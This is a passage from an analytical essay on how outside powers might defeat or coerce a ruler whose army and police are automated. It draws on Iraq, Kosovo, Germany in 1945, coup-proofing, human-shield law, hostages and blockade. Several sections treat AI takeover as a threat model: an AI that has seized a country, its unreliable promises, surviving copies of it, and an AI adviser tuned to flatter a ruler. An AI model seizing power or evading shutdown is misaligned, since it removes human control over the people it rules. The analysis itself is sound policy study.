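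| Vietnamese communist, 1963–1972 | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Iraqi, Jan–Feb 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three conditions were either all present or all absent in each case, so these cases can't show which mattered most. Casualties were a poor guide to whether troops would stop fighting. Vietnam's communist forces had the most dead of any army in the comparison, yet few of their main-force troops surrendered, and some units in earlier wars fought on after losing up to 90 per cent of their people.

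Two of the conditions would still hurt an automated defence, since bombing would destroy machines and cutting supply lines would leave the rest short of batteries and ammunition. But the intervener would have to disable each machine or cut off its supplies, whereas in 1991 the sight of one tank exploding could make several other crews walk away. The 10,000 Iraqis who died were only 2.5 per cent of the force. That figure somewhat exaggerates the difference between human and automated forces, because the coalition was mainly trying to destroy tanks and guns rather than kill soldiers.

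These victories were easy for reasons besides desertion. The American political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Perfect Enemy* that the 1991 war chiefly showed how easy it is to overrun an enemy with poor defences, planning, leadership and morale. In 2003 Saddam did not systematically mine the roads to Baghdad or destroy the bridges. On 2 April, with American forces approaching from the south, he ordered the divisions facing them to move north of the city to meet an imaginary attack from Jordan. Automating those divisions would not have prevented this mistake, because robots would have carried out the order at least as promptly.

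### An intact army and an overrun state

Sometimes a ruler gives in while his army can still fight. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a province whose Albanian majority they were driving out. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001) found that the bombing had done little damage to the army. NATO credited its aircraft with hitting 93 tanks, about 9 per cent of Yugoslavia's 1,029. Yugoslavia declared a net loss of only nine tanks under an arms control agreement that let other countries audit its figures. Milosevic said 462 soldiers and 114 police officers had died. Hosmer thinks this is too low, but even a much higher number would have been small for forces of more than 200,000.

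Hosmer concludes that Milosevic yielded mainly because he feared worse bombing. Serbs had rallied behind him at first, but after about a month they were tired of air raid alerts and worried about survival. Protests broke out in towns that usually supported him. His associates were losing factories, and Russia, which he had expected to take his side, endorsed NATO's terms. He seems to have believed that if he refused, NATO would destroy every remaining bridge and power station. He had reason to fear the winter, because three-quarters of Serbian homes depended on electricity for heating.

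Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* suggests instead that Milosevic agreed to the terms as part of a scheme with Moscow in which Russian troops would hold north-eastern Kosovo for Serbia. The scheme failed after Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania refused to let Russian transport aircraft through. Both accounts may be partly right, since the bombing could explain why he wanted the war to end, and the scheme could explain why he thought the terms were acceptable.

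Kosovo looks like the most encouraging precedent for an intervener, because its success didn't depend on Yugoslav soldiers giving up. But according to Hosmer, Milosevic judged his options almost entirely by how they affected his hold on power, and people could still take that power away. They did so in October 2000, when he tried to stay in office after losing an election and the police and army would not crush the crowds. A ruler whose police were also robots would have had much less to fear from a cold and angry public. NATO was also asking Milosevic to give up control of one province, and a ruler would presumably resist harder if asked to leave office.

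Germany in 1945 is a better guide to fighting an army that does not stop fighting. Years of bombing had wrecked its cities without making Adolf Hitler surrender, and the Allied armies had to overrun most of the country. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated that about 1.2 million German soldiers died in the last months of the war. Many soldiers surrendered, including more than 300,000 in the Ruhr in April, but many others kept fighting, partly because they feared Soviet captivity and their own military courts. The general surrender came only after Soviet troops had fought their way into central Berlin and Hitler had killed himself. His successor, Karl Dönitz, authorised it, and most of the remaining forces obeyed.

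An automated defence would probably resist more like Germany than like Iraq, unless the intervener could disable many of the machines at once. Few coalitions would have an army as large as the Allies had in 1945, or accept losses as heavy as theirs. Ending the war might also be harder. Dönitz's office let him order Hitler's forces to surrender, but the successor to a ruler with an automated army might need codes that only the dead ruler knew.

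### Why dictators' armies often fight badly

Some dictators deliberately weaken their own armies to prevent coups. Measures that keep an army from overthrowing its ruler are called coup-proofing, and they often make the army less able to fight. Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, explains differences between authoritarian armies by how they promote officers, train, arrange command and manage information.

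*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) describes what a ruler who fears a coup does in each of these areas. He holds back or punishes talented officers, because someone who wins battles can also lead a conspiracy. He limits exercises, especially near the capital, since they give officers an excuse to move troops and weapons into position. He makes commanders ask permission for minor decisions, and moves them between posts often so that they don't form bonds with their soldiers. He restricts communication between units, and officers learn not to report bad news.

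A ruler may accept these drawbacks even when he has a dangerous enemy abroad, because a coup can remove him overnight, while a foreign war usually leaves him some time to adjust.

Saddam's Iraq had most of these faults. He gave important commands to relatives and members of his clan, set up rival forces with separate chains of command, and banned regular army and Republican Guard units from Baghdad. The best evidence that such practices affect how well an army fights comes from earlier in his rule. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) found that Iraq's army fought much better in the later years of its 1980–88 war with Iran, after Saddam came to see the threats to him differently and changed how he ran the army. Iraq had the same ruler throughout, so dictatorship alone can't explain the earlier poor performance.

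Loyal machines would remove much of the reason for coup-proofing. A ruler could let robot units act without permission, rehearse attacks beside his palace and share all their data with one another, because they would have no ambitions of their own to turn them against him. An intervener would then face a dictator's army that fought as well as its hardware and software allowed.

Automation would help personal dictators most. Talmadge expects the worst coup-proofing where one man dominates a weak state or where the army has seized power before. Well-established single-party states would gain less because they have less to fear from their officers. She cites North Vietnam's army and China's army in Korea in 1950 as examples of forces that such states organised for war. A takeover of the kind Forethought describes would produce a personal dictator.

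Automation would not cure a ruler's bad judgement. Saddam Hussein's advisers told him what he wanted to hear, and his generals lied about how ready their troops were. An honest AI adviser might have corrected him, but a ruler who punishes unwelcome advice could have his technicians adjust the AI until it agreed with him.

### Shared flaws, and fear of the people who run the software

When a human army collapses, some units usually stay while others run, but a shared flaw of the kind Forethought warned of could stop most of an automated defence within minutes. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and an automated defence might have nobody to do that.

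An intervener's chance of causing such a failure is hard to estimate. CrowdStrike's update reached so many machines because their owners had trusted the company to install it. An intervener would have to find a flaw, get its code past the ruler's protections and keep the plan secret until the day of the attack. The ruler could make this harder by using several kinds of software, updating a few machines at a time and keeping some permanently offline. A successful attack might work only once, so the intervener's troops would need to be ready to move before the ruler's defences recovered.

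In 1991 Iraqi deserters crossed the lines and told the coalition that morale was falling. An intervener looking for a software flaw in an automated defence might see no sign of progress until it found one, and it could not safely plan an invasion around a flaw that might not exist.

The ruler would worry about the software too, because the engineers who maintain the robots might plot against him even though the robots themselves wouldn't. One engineer with the right access could do more than a rebellious general who had to persuade his troops. The ruler might respond with a new form of coup-proofing, such as hiring engineers for loyalty rather than skill, forbidding teams to see one another's code, giving rival contractors separate robot forces, or requiring his personal approval for every large movement.

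These precautions could bring back many of the faults that automation was meant to remove. Drones from rival contractors might not share targets, much as Saddam's competing forces failed to coordinate, and machines that had to wait for approval would lose their advantage in speed. But separate forces would protect the ruler against a single flaw, so he would have to choose between an efficient army that one person or fault could disable and a clumsier one that was safer for him.

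No ruler has yet had to make this choice, so the argument rests on an analogy with officers. The analogy seems reasonable because Talmadge's explanation depends on a ruler's fear of being overthrown by whoever controls his weapons, whether or not they are soldiers. A ruler might avoid the problem if he could verify for himself that the software obeyed only him, but few heads of state could do that without trusting an expert or another AI.

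### Whom an intervener could still coerce

If the machines keep fighting, an intervener can try to make the ruler order them to stop. *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996), the best-known study of doing this from the air, analyses more than thirty air campaigns. Pape found that hurting civilians with bombing rarely changes a government's mind. Bombing works best through what he calls denial, convincing the enemy that his military strategy will fail. He also found little evidence that killing leaders works, and the survival of Iran's government after the attacks of 2026 fits that finding.

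Critics have challenged both Pape's categories and his conclusion. According to War on the Rocks, scholars often found his division of air strategies too mechanistic. One bomb on a power station can darken homes and stop an arms factory, which makes it both punishment and denial. A critique that borrows the title of Pape's *Bombing to Win*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, argues that strategic bombing can be effective and that denial is hard to achieve, especially with air power alone or in the nuclear age.

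Kosovo, which came three years after Pape's book, is the hardest case for his argument. In Hosmer's account, Milosevic gave in largely because of the damage to bridges, factories and electricity, and the damage to Yugoslavia's army hardly mattered. A defender of Pape can reply that Milosevic also feared a NATO invasion, but Hosmer treats this as a lesser influence because NATO would have needed two or three months to assemble enough troops. Even if Kosovo is an exception to Pape's argument, it isn't evidence that bombing civilians works, because NATO tried to avoid killing them. Hosmer thinks this restraint helped to keep the alliance together.

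Hurting civilians should work even less well against an automated defence, because there would be no soldiers to join them against the ruler. Denial would depend on convincing the ruler that his machines were losing. He might be easier to convince than Saddam was, because reliable sensors would give him an accurate count of his losses. But he could also use those sensors to see when the intervener was running short of missiles.

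Hosmer's list of what has made governments accept American terms is useful because it doesn't mention soldiers' morale or public opinion. Leaders accepted when they believed that they faced stalemate or defeat, that waiting would not improve the terms, that they could not stop the bombing, and that further damage would hurt them more than the concessions. A ruler with an automated defence could believe all four. But he would weigh the damage differently, and might care more about his robot factories than about his people's heating.

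A ruler would also compare conceding with his personal alternatives. In 1991 Saddam refused to leave Kuwait unconditionally, apparently because he thought a lost battle would be less dangerous to his rule than a humiliating retreat. A ruler who expects prison or execution has little reason to negotiate, so an intervener might do better to offer him a safe way out. In September 1994 Haiti's military ruler, Raoul Cédras, agreed to step down while American paratroopers were flying towards the country. He went into exile in Panama, and the United States agreed to rent his houses in Haiti. Cédras knew his small army would lose, but a ruler with a strong automated defence might wait for a better offer or refuse all of them.

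The ruler's people could keep some influence if he needed their work. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that control of automated infrastructure may come to matter more to a state than taxes from a large workforce. One commenter objected that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. If he has automated the army but still needs miners, electricians and farmers, bombing that drove them to strike might put pressure on him, but if he has automated their work too, it would mostly harm them.

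An AI in command might negotiate if it had goals that an intervener could help or obstruct, but it would have no pride to protect and perhaps no fear of punishment. Trust would be difficult because the intervener could not tell whether the AI meant to keep an agreement, and the AI could not be sure that its enemies would leave it running once it had disarmed. Governments at war have the same problem, but they can exchange hostages, admit inspectors or point to a record of keeping their word. An AI that had just seized a country would have no such record, and inspectors might not understand its code.

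The AI running the defence could surrender in the narrow sense of ordering its machines to stand down. The intervener would still have to ask whether other copies of the AI existed, and whether every machine had received the order and accepted it as genuine. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer in the Philippines, believed that leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were forged, and gave up only in 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty. An offline drone with strict rules about whom to obey could similarly reject a genuine order to stand down.

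### Governing the country after the machines stop

The collapse of Iraq's army in 2003 made the invasion easier but the occupation harder. American planners had counted on Iraqi soldiers, police and officials to help keep order, but almost all of them had gone home. Looting spread, and RAND found that the coalition had too few troops to stop it or to guard arms depots and borders. Many of those who had gone home knew how to fight and where to find weapons, and some joined the insurgency.

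By a common rule of thumb, an occupier needs 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people, so the coalition needed 500,000 by this rule, but it had fewer than 200,000 troops there. An automated state might leave the occupier even fewer trained people to recruit than Iraq did, because machines would have replaced its police as well as its soldiers. The occupier would have to supply a whole police force or take over the ruler's robots. Using the robots could greatly reduce the number of people it needed, but residents who had lived under them might see little difference between the old ruler and the new one.

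Defeating an automated army would at least leave no large body of dismissed soldiers. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Downes argues that foreign-imposed regime change can lead to civil war partly because the defeated army scatters and takes its weapons with it. Robots would not form an insurgency by themselves, but people could collect and reprogram them, and others might lie hidden and dormant with their last orders still active. An occupier would need specialists to find and disarm these machines for years, as with landmines, and people to restart the water, power and hospitals that had run on the ruler's software.

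The political record is poor even without that problem. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Downes and Jonathan Monten tested whether 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century made the target countries more democratic. They tried to allow for interveners not choosing their targets at random. Replacing the leader did little for democracy by itself. Building new institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, helped only in fairly rich, homogeneous societies with some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan had these advantages after 1945, but most of the likely targets do not.

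These results measure how often regime change produced democracy, which is a more demanding test than whether it ended a threat. An intervener that only wanted a less dangerous ruler might be satisfied with what the United States got in Venezuela in 2026. It is also unclear how the finding about wealth applies to an automated country, where machines could make average income high while most people had no jobs, savings or organisations of their own.

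### The nuclear limit

Nuclear weapons could rule out an intervention even if the intervener were certain to win the conventional fighting. A ruler's threat to use them is most believable when the attacker wants to remove him or occupy the state, because he would then have little left to protect by holding back. The threat is less believable in response to a small strike, because using a nuclear weapon would risk everything he still had.

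States have attacked nuclear-armed opponents, but with limited aims. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in territory Israel had occupied since 1967. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Pakistani troops crossed into the Indian-held heights of Kargil in 1999. Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, and in August 2024 it invaded Russia's Kursk region, holding part of it for months. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, bombarded each other for four days. None of these attackers tried to conquer its opponent's heartland.

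This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the attackers could not have taken an enemy capital. Ukraine, for example, could not have marched on Moscow even if Russia had no nuclear weapons. The American record is stronger evidence, because the United States had the means to overthrow many governments. It invaded Iraq in 2003 and helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, when neither country had a nuclear weapon, but it has not invaded North Korea since that country's first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea's artillery, which can reach Seoul, is another reason for caution. RAND noted in 2007 that the invasion of Iraq might encourage other states to seek nuclear weapons, although it had also apparently helped persuade Gaddafi to give up his programme.

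An intervener might try to destroy the weapons first, but it would need to find all of them. If it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, independent of the others, it would have a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten in a small arsenal. With 50 warheads the chance would be about 0.5 per cent, and on average five would survive. The ruler's missile defences and decoys would lower the odds further.

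Automation could also remove the safeguard of human judgement from a nuclear launch. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A ruler who orders a launch currently has to rely on officers who may doubt the warning or see no reason to die with him. If he set software to launch when he died or lost contact, killing him could start the nuclear war that the intervener most wanted to avoid.

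## Civilians as shield, hostage or ally

Civilians could affect an intervention in three ways. As shields, they are so close to a target that an attack would probably kill them, which may persuade the intervener to hold off. As hostages, they may be nowhere near a target, but the ruler threatens to harm them unless the attack stops. As allies, they help the intervener with information, sabotage or revolt. Automation would change all three, because the ruler would depend much less on the people he was endangering.

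### The law on human shields

Under Article 28 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, a state at war may not use a protected person's presence to make a place immune from attack. Article 34 bans taking hostages. But Article 4 mostly limits "protected persons" to people in the hands of a country that is not their own. Article 28 would therefore prohibit a ruler from chaining foreign engineers to his radars but not from chaining his own citizens there.

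Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, closes this gap. Its Article 51(7) covers all civilians and also forbids states to direct their movements to shield military operations. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concludes in *Rule 97. Human Shields* that the ban is customary law, which binds every state, and that it also applies in civil wars.

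Under the ICRC's definition, a ruler uses human shields only if he puts civilians and military targets together specifically to prevent an attack. A ruler who stored drones beneath blocks of flats simply because the garages were there might not meet that definition, but he would still be neglecting a duty to keep military targets away from crowded areas where feasible. Drones without crews would make this kind of storage easier.

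An attacker still has legal duties when the defender uses shields. He must take precautions, which include checking that the target is military, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and giving a warning if circumstances permit. The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage, though the law sets no numerical ratio.

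Lawyers disagree about how human shields should count when judging whether an attack is proportionate. Just Security objected that under the Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual, no amount of harm to human shields could make an attack disproportionate. The Pentagon changed this rule in 2016. According to Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual*, civilians forced to act as shields now keep their ordinary protection, but an attacker may consider the defender's responsibility when judging harm to voluntary shields. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* adds that an attacker who fails to take feasible precautions may share responsibility for shields' injuries.

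Suppose an attack on a missile depot would kill 100 human shields, and the commander thinks destroying the depot could justify at most 60 civilian deaths. If shields count in full, he must not attack. If each counts as half a civilian, the total is 50 and he may attack. If they count for nothing, he may attack however many shields are there.

Some lawyers argue for ignoring human shields because rulers would stop using them if they never worked, which would save more civilians in the long run. Just Security's article on the revised manual replies that proportionality compares only civilian harm and military advantage, and the defender's crime changes neither. The hope of discouraging future shielding is also too speculative to count as a concrete and direct advantage. Deterrence may also fail in practice, because a ruler could still gain from his shields' deaths by showing the bodies on television.

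Civilians who volunteer as shields may lose their protection, because civilians are not protected while they take a direct part in hostilities. In the ICRC's view, voluntary shields take a direct part only if they physically obstruct an attack. People sitting on a road might do this to an armoured column, but a crowd linking arms around a power station does not physically obstruct a bomber. Some experts would also remove protection from volunteers whose presence creates only a legal obstacle to an attack.

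An attacker can seldom tell who is a volunteer. In November 1997, during a dispute over weapons inspections, hundreds of Iraqi families moved into about 80 palaces and industrial sites. *Putting Noncombatants at Risk* (2003), a CIA paper published shortly before the invasion of Iraq, reports that food rations attracted many of them and that ruling party officials coerced others. The paper served the American case against Saddam Hussein, but its account of mixed motives is plausible, and a pilot could not have known why any particular family was there.

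### How well shields have worked

Iraq used foreigners as both shields and hostages after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. By late October it had sent more than 800 people to strategic sites, including dams, refineries and weapons plants. The CIA paper counts between 30 and 70 sites, while *The Persian Gulf Hostages* (Murdoch, 1995), a master's thesis by an American naval officer, counts at least 75. Guards kept the captives in groups of eight to ten and moved them every few days. Saddam also offered to free all the foreigners he was holding if the coalition promised not to attack.

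The coalition refused, and on 6 December 1990 Saddam Hussein announced the hostages' release. According to a chronology on the Pentagon's Gulf War website, GulfLINK (1996), he said he no longer needed them as shields. The coalition's bombing began six weeks later.

Murdoch thinks Saddam never expected the captives to stop an air attack. Iraq moved machinery out of its weapons plants while captives were still living there, and guards had orders to take them to bomb shelters if an attack came. The captives were more useful for dividing the coalition, and Saddam may have feared that their deaths would make him lose power. But Murdoch also cites evidence that American planners had prepared to avoid the sites where the captives were held. If Saddam had kept them, he might have protected some of those sites without preventing the war.

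Civilians can't deter an attack if the attacker doesn't know they are there. On the night of 12 February 1991, American aircraft bombed a bunker in Baghdad's Al-Firdus district that planners believed was a military command post. The planners did not know that civilians were sheltering there. Iraq reported at least 293 dead, mostly women and children. According to Just Security's analysis of the Iran campaign, the deaths hampered attacks near the centre of Baghdad for the rest of the war.

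Threats worked for longer in Bosnia. After NATO bombed an ammunition depot in May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces seized more than 200 United Nations peacekeepers and held some at likely targets, including ammunition bunkers and a radar site. NATO then stopped bombing. In July the same forces attacked Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, and threatened to kill captured Dutch peacekeepers and shell the refugees if NATO's air strikes continued. NATO called off the strikes, and Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. At the end of August, after the UN had moved its exposed troops to safety, NATO began a much larger bombing campaign.

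The evidence from Serbia in 1999 is more ambiguous. Crowds gathered on bridges in Belgrade and Novi Sad, many people wearing paper targets. NATO destroyed all three of Novi Sad's bridges over the Danube, but Belgrade's bridges survived. The crowds may have helped, though President Jacques Chirac later credited France's opposition to the strikes. Volunteers also have to leave eventually, and an attacker can wait until they do.

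The worst case is probably Mosul, the Iraqi city that Islamic State (IS) held from 2014 until Iraqi forces and an American-led coalition recaptured it in 2017. Amnesty International found that IS had forced thousands of civilians from nearby areas into the combat zone in the west of the city. IS fighters welded doors shut, booby-trapped entrances and killed people who tried to leave. In March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a bomb on a building to kill two snipers. American investigators found that the bomb had set off explosives inside and that at least 105 civilians had died.

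UN News' *UN report concludes ISIL committed 'international crimes' during Mosul battle* (2017) reports that at least 2,521 civilians were killed in nine months, mostly by IS, which executed 741 of them. An Associated Press investigation, published in The Times of Israel as *9,000-plus died in battle for Mosul*, put the total between 9,000 and 11,000. According to Amnesty International, the investigation attributed at least 3,200 of these deaths to Iraqi or coalition fire. The UN figure was a minimum, and rescuers were still digging bodies out of the rubble that autumn.

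Mosul fell despite the use of human shields, but the battle was slow and killed thousands of civilians. An automated defence could make a similar battle worse, because machines could stop civilians from leaving the combat zone without tiring, taking bribes or feeling pity.

### Power stations and other dual-use targets

A dual-use target serves both military and civilian purposes. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Its civilian uses still count in the proportionality assessment. Nuclear power stations, dams and dykes have additional protection because attacks on them could release radiation or cause floods.

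In spring 2026 President Trump repeatedly threatened Iran's electricity supply. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) called this a threat to commit war crimes. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026), an article on a Duke University website, argues that power stations supporting military operations can be lawful targets if the attack passes the proportionality test. These positions conflict less than they seem, because an argument for bombing particular power stations does not justify bombing all of them.

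On 7 April, hours before Trump's deadline for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, an Iranian official called on young people, athletes, artists and students to form human chains around power stations. Mroue, Rising and Magdy (2026), in *Iran’s president says 14 million have offered to risk their lives*, noted that Iran had used such chains at nuclear sites before, but that it was unclear who would come this time. Later that day Roytburg (2026), in *Iranians begin forming human chains around power plants ahead of Trump’s deadline*, reported videos of people forming them. The ceasefire of 8 April averted the threatened attack, so nobody knows whether the chains would have deterred it. Trump repeated the threat later that month, against "every single Power Plant, and every single Bridge" (Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*).

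An open letter by more than 100 legal experts, republished in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*, cites a count of at least 1,443 civilians killed in the campaign between 28 February and 23 March, or about 60 a day. Of these, 217 were children. Ifri's *Fury from the Skies*, a summary of Noël and Tenenbaum's study, says the attackers first tried to paralyse the government, then to wear it down, and then to coerce it, which their original plan had ruled out. By August their targets increasingly included dual-use sites. Iran had not complied after five months, which fits Pape's doubts about punishing civilians, although the attackers were also hitting military targets.

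The argument for bombing power stations is weaker in one respect against an automated defence, because a few generators could keep its drones and ground robots charged. Blacking out a city would give an intervener little immediate advantage over machines in the field, but it would cut power to hospitals and water pumps. The advantage would be larger if the power station supplied a drone factory, but a strike on the factory or its own substation might achieve the same result with less harm, and the attacker would then have a duty to choose it.

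Factories without workers would be easier to attack lawfully. Bombing an ordinary arms plant during working hours may kill hundreds of employees, but an automated plant in open country could be empty. To shield it with civilians, the ruler would have to bring them there, which would make his intent obvious.

Automation could make much of a country dual-use, serving both civilians and the military. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses belonging to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, killing eight employees. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* found no apparent connection between the warehouses and the war. Such connections might be common in a country where the same robots delivered groceries and ammunition, and the same data centre supported hospitals and military targeting. An intervener might then have more lawful targets, and attacking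 them might kill more civilians.

### When the ruler no longer needs his hostages

Civilian shields deter an attack because they are close to its targets. Taking hostages relies instead on the ruler's threat to kill them, which is believable only if he might be better off carrying it out than backing down.

Suppose he expects to gain G by carrying out the threat, mainly because the intervener might stop. He weighs this against the lost work of the people he kills (W), the risk that his own forces refuse or turn on him (R), foreign punishment (P), and the protection he loses when the hostages are dead (H). He has a reason to go ahead if G is greater than W + R + P + H.

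Automation would bring W and R close to zero. A ruler who relies on farmers, miners and taxpayers makes himself poorer by killing them, and he has to find soldiers willing to do it. If machines grow the food, dig the ore and carry out the killing, he faces neither constraint. A threat that would once have been a bluff might then be sincere, although P and H would remain.

A ruler who threatens a whole population could carry out the threat a little at a time for years and still have almost all his hostages. In a country of 25 million, killing 10,000 people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of the population under threat. The usual reply, that a ruler who kills his hostages loses his protection, is persuasive when there are 800 hostages, because killing 100 uses up an eighth of them.

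A better counter-argument is that restraint makes sense for the intervener only if it keeps civilians alive. The Srebrenica massacre showed that giving in might not save them, and it helped persuade NATO governments to bomb on a larger scale in August 1995. A ruler who starts killing civilians may therefore provoke the attack he was trying to prevent. A ruler who has no use for his people will also find it hard to convince anyone that they will be safe once the intervener leaves.

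A hostage bargain requires each side to trust a promise that the other will have reasons to break, and the intervener's promise may be just as hard to believe as the hostage-taker's. In November 1990 the British politician Tony Benn urged Saddam to delay a vote on using force by freeing his captives. According to Murdoch, Saddam asked how Benn could know that the Americans would not attack anyway.

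Even a ruler with a robot army would need some people. If a few hundred mechanics keep his machines running, killing hostages from their families or home towns could turn the mechanics against him. He may also want doctors, foreign trade and a population to rule over. An AI in command might want none of these, and it would have no reason to fear a war crimes court.

Threatening civilians or using them as shields can work only if the intervener cares about them. A government fighting to save the population would be the easiest to deter this way, and one fighting to stop drone attacks on its own cities would be harder. Foreign hostages may give a ruler more influence than his own citizens would, because foreign governments have to answer to the hostages' families.

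### Blockade

A blockade avoids bombing civilians directly, and Just Security's analysis of the Iran campaign gives a reason to think it can coerce a government better than air strikes. A government can choose to absorb each raid as a separate event, but losses from a blockade continue until the government breaks it by force or negotiates an end to it.

Against an automated defence, however, the loss would mostly fall on people. At about half a kilogram of dry food each, 25 million people need 12,500 tonnes a day. At 3 kilograms each, including the explosive, 12,000 small drones, roughly Ukraine's daily output in 2025, weigh 36 tonnes, so the food weighs nearly 350 times as much. A ruler who could smuggle in a few lorryloads a day might keep his drones flying while a city went hungry. A country that grew its own food but imported all its motors would be in a different position.

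Historians' estimates of civilian deaths from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War range from about 400,000 to more than 700,000. Hunger also contributed to strikes, mutiny and revolution, which, together with defeats at the front, ended the war. Robots wouldn't strike or mutiny, so an intervener's blockade could cause hunger without having the same political effect.

The law restricts blockades too. Additional Protocol I prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. Under Article 23 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, states must let through medical supplies for civilians, and essential food for children under 15, expectant mothers and maternity cases. A state may refuse if it has serious reasons to fear that the enemy will divert the goods or gain a definite military or economic advantage from them. The case for refusing food is much weaker when the enemy's army is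 automated and does not need it, though the ruler could still sell the food or use it to reward obedience.

A blockade aimed at machines would stop chips, motors, battery cells and explosives but allow food and medicine. This would be easier to defend morally, though inspectors would have to search every cargo for small parts with many civilian uses. It would probably work best before the ruler had built up stockpiles.

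### The population as an ally

Local people can help most by telling an intervener where targets are. Israel's attack on Iran's air defences in 2025 relied on agents and hidden drone bases inside the country. It needed only a few well-placed people and did not depend on public support.

The attackers in 2026 hoped that Iran's government would fall, but no armed uprising came. Iran's president claimed that 14 million people had volunteered to fight. The government produced that figure after a campaign of text messages and state broadcasts, so it is poor evidence of enthusiasm. People can hate their government without welcoming those who bomb their city. Mroue and his colleagues quote a young man in a Tehran coffee shop who felt "stuck between the blades of a pair of scissors".

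Iraq in 1991 shows the danger of relying on revolt. In February, President George H. W. Bush publicly encouraged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein. After the Iraqi army's defeat in Kuwait, rebels took control of most of Iraq's provinces, but the United States did not support them, and the surviving loyal forces killed tens of thousands of people. Libya's rebels succeeded in 2011 with NATO air support.

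Both rebellions got weapons and trained fighters from soldiers who had changed sides. An automated army would supply neither. Rebels might capture and reprogram drones, but they'd have to do it before the ruler's other drones found them.

Surveillance would make it hard for civilians to organise opposition. When East Germany collapsed in 1989, its secret police had about 91,000 staff and roughly twice as many informants, for a population of 16 million. A state using software could read every message and track every face with far fewer people, and the software could not secretly sympathise with the opposition.

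A ruler who did not need workers could tolerate the mistakes such software would make. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 25 million people are helping the intervener, and the software identifies 90 per cent of them but also accuses one in every 1,000 innocent people. It would correctly accuse 900 people and wrongly accuse about 25,000. A government that depended on the work and goodwill of those 25,000 would hesitate to arrest them all, but a ruler with automated factories, police and prisons could do so.

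People who avoid phones and cameras could still carry a message or cut a cable. If the intervener's hackers got into the surveillance cameras, they might track the ruler's convoy. The most useful allies would probably be the technicians and household staff the ruler still needed nearby, since ordinary people would know little about the software and could not stop the machines by going on strike. These allies would therefore be more useful for removing the ruler than for occupying the country, although an occupier would later need many more allies to run it.

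### Whether an intervener should attack

The strongest moral argument for intervening is that an automated dictatorship might never end by itself. Other tyrannies have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or workers stopped working. If neither could happen, not intervening would leave the population, their children and their grandchildren under the same rule.

Whether an intervention saves lives overall depends heavily on how long the regime would otherwise last. Suppose the intervention would kill 50,000 civilians, while the ruler would otherwise kill 5,000 a year. If he would have fallen after five years anyway, even an intervention certain to succeed would kill twice as many people as it saved. If he or his heirs would last 50 years, success would prevent 250,000 deaths, and a one-in-five chance of it would be enough to break even. This calculation leaves out freedom, which is most of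 what the intervener would be fighting for. It also leaves out the possibility that a failed attempt would lead the ruler to kill more people, in which case the chance of success would have to be higher than one in five.

Nobody can predict such numbers with much confidence. Governments have often underestimated how long their wars would last, and those planning an attack have a reason to exaggerate how long the ruler would survive without one.

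Comparing the number of people killed with the number saved may also be the wrong test. Many philosophers think killing people is worse than failing to save them, so an intervener would need a much larger benefit to justify the deaths it caused. It would still be responsible for deciding to kill civilians even if the ruler was guilty of putting them in danger, which is also the objection to discounting the deaths of human shields.

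Civilians' consent would help justify the risk to them, but it might be impossible to obtain. Some may reasonably accept a risk of dying to be free, and outsiders would be presumptuous to assume that they would rather stay oppressed. Others may prefer not to take that risk, and neither group can decide for everyone else. Heavy surveillance would rule out an honest opinion poll. Exiles would speak for some of those inside, but would not face the bombing themselves.

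Attacking an automated army is in one respect easier to justify than attacking a conventional one, because destroying robots harms nobody by itself. Conscripts are often victims of the same ruler, and many thousands of Iraqi soldiers died in 1991 in a war they had not chosen. If an intervener could confine the fighting to machines in empty country, it could free people while doing much less harm, but the ruler would have strong reason to bring the fighting into the cities.

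The responsibility to protect is the main international principle on this subject. At a UN summit in 2005, governments agreed that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails, other states may act through the Security Council, by force if necessary. The commission that proposed the idea in 2001 said that force should be a last resort, be proportionate and have a reasonable prospect of success.

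Dictatorship alone does not meet this standard, so a ruler who seized power with robots and then killed few people would not qualify, however permanent his rule looked. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could also veto action, and Russia and China became more suspicious of the principle after NATO helped overthrow Libya's government in 2011 under a mandate to protect civilians. A state the ruler had attacked would have a separate right to defend itself, but that right wouldn't automatically cover replacing him.

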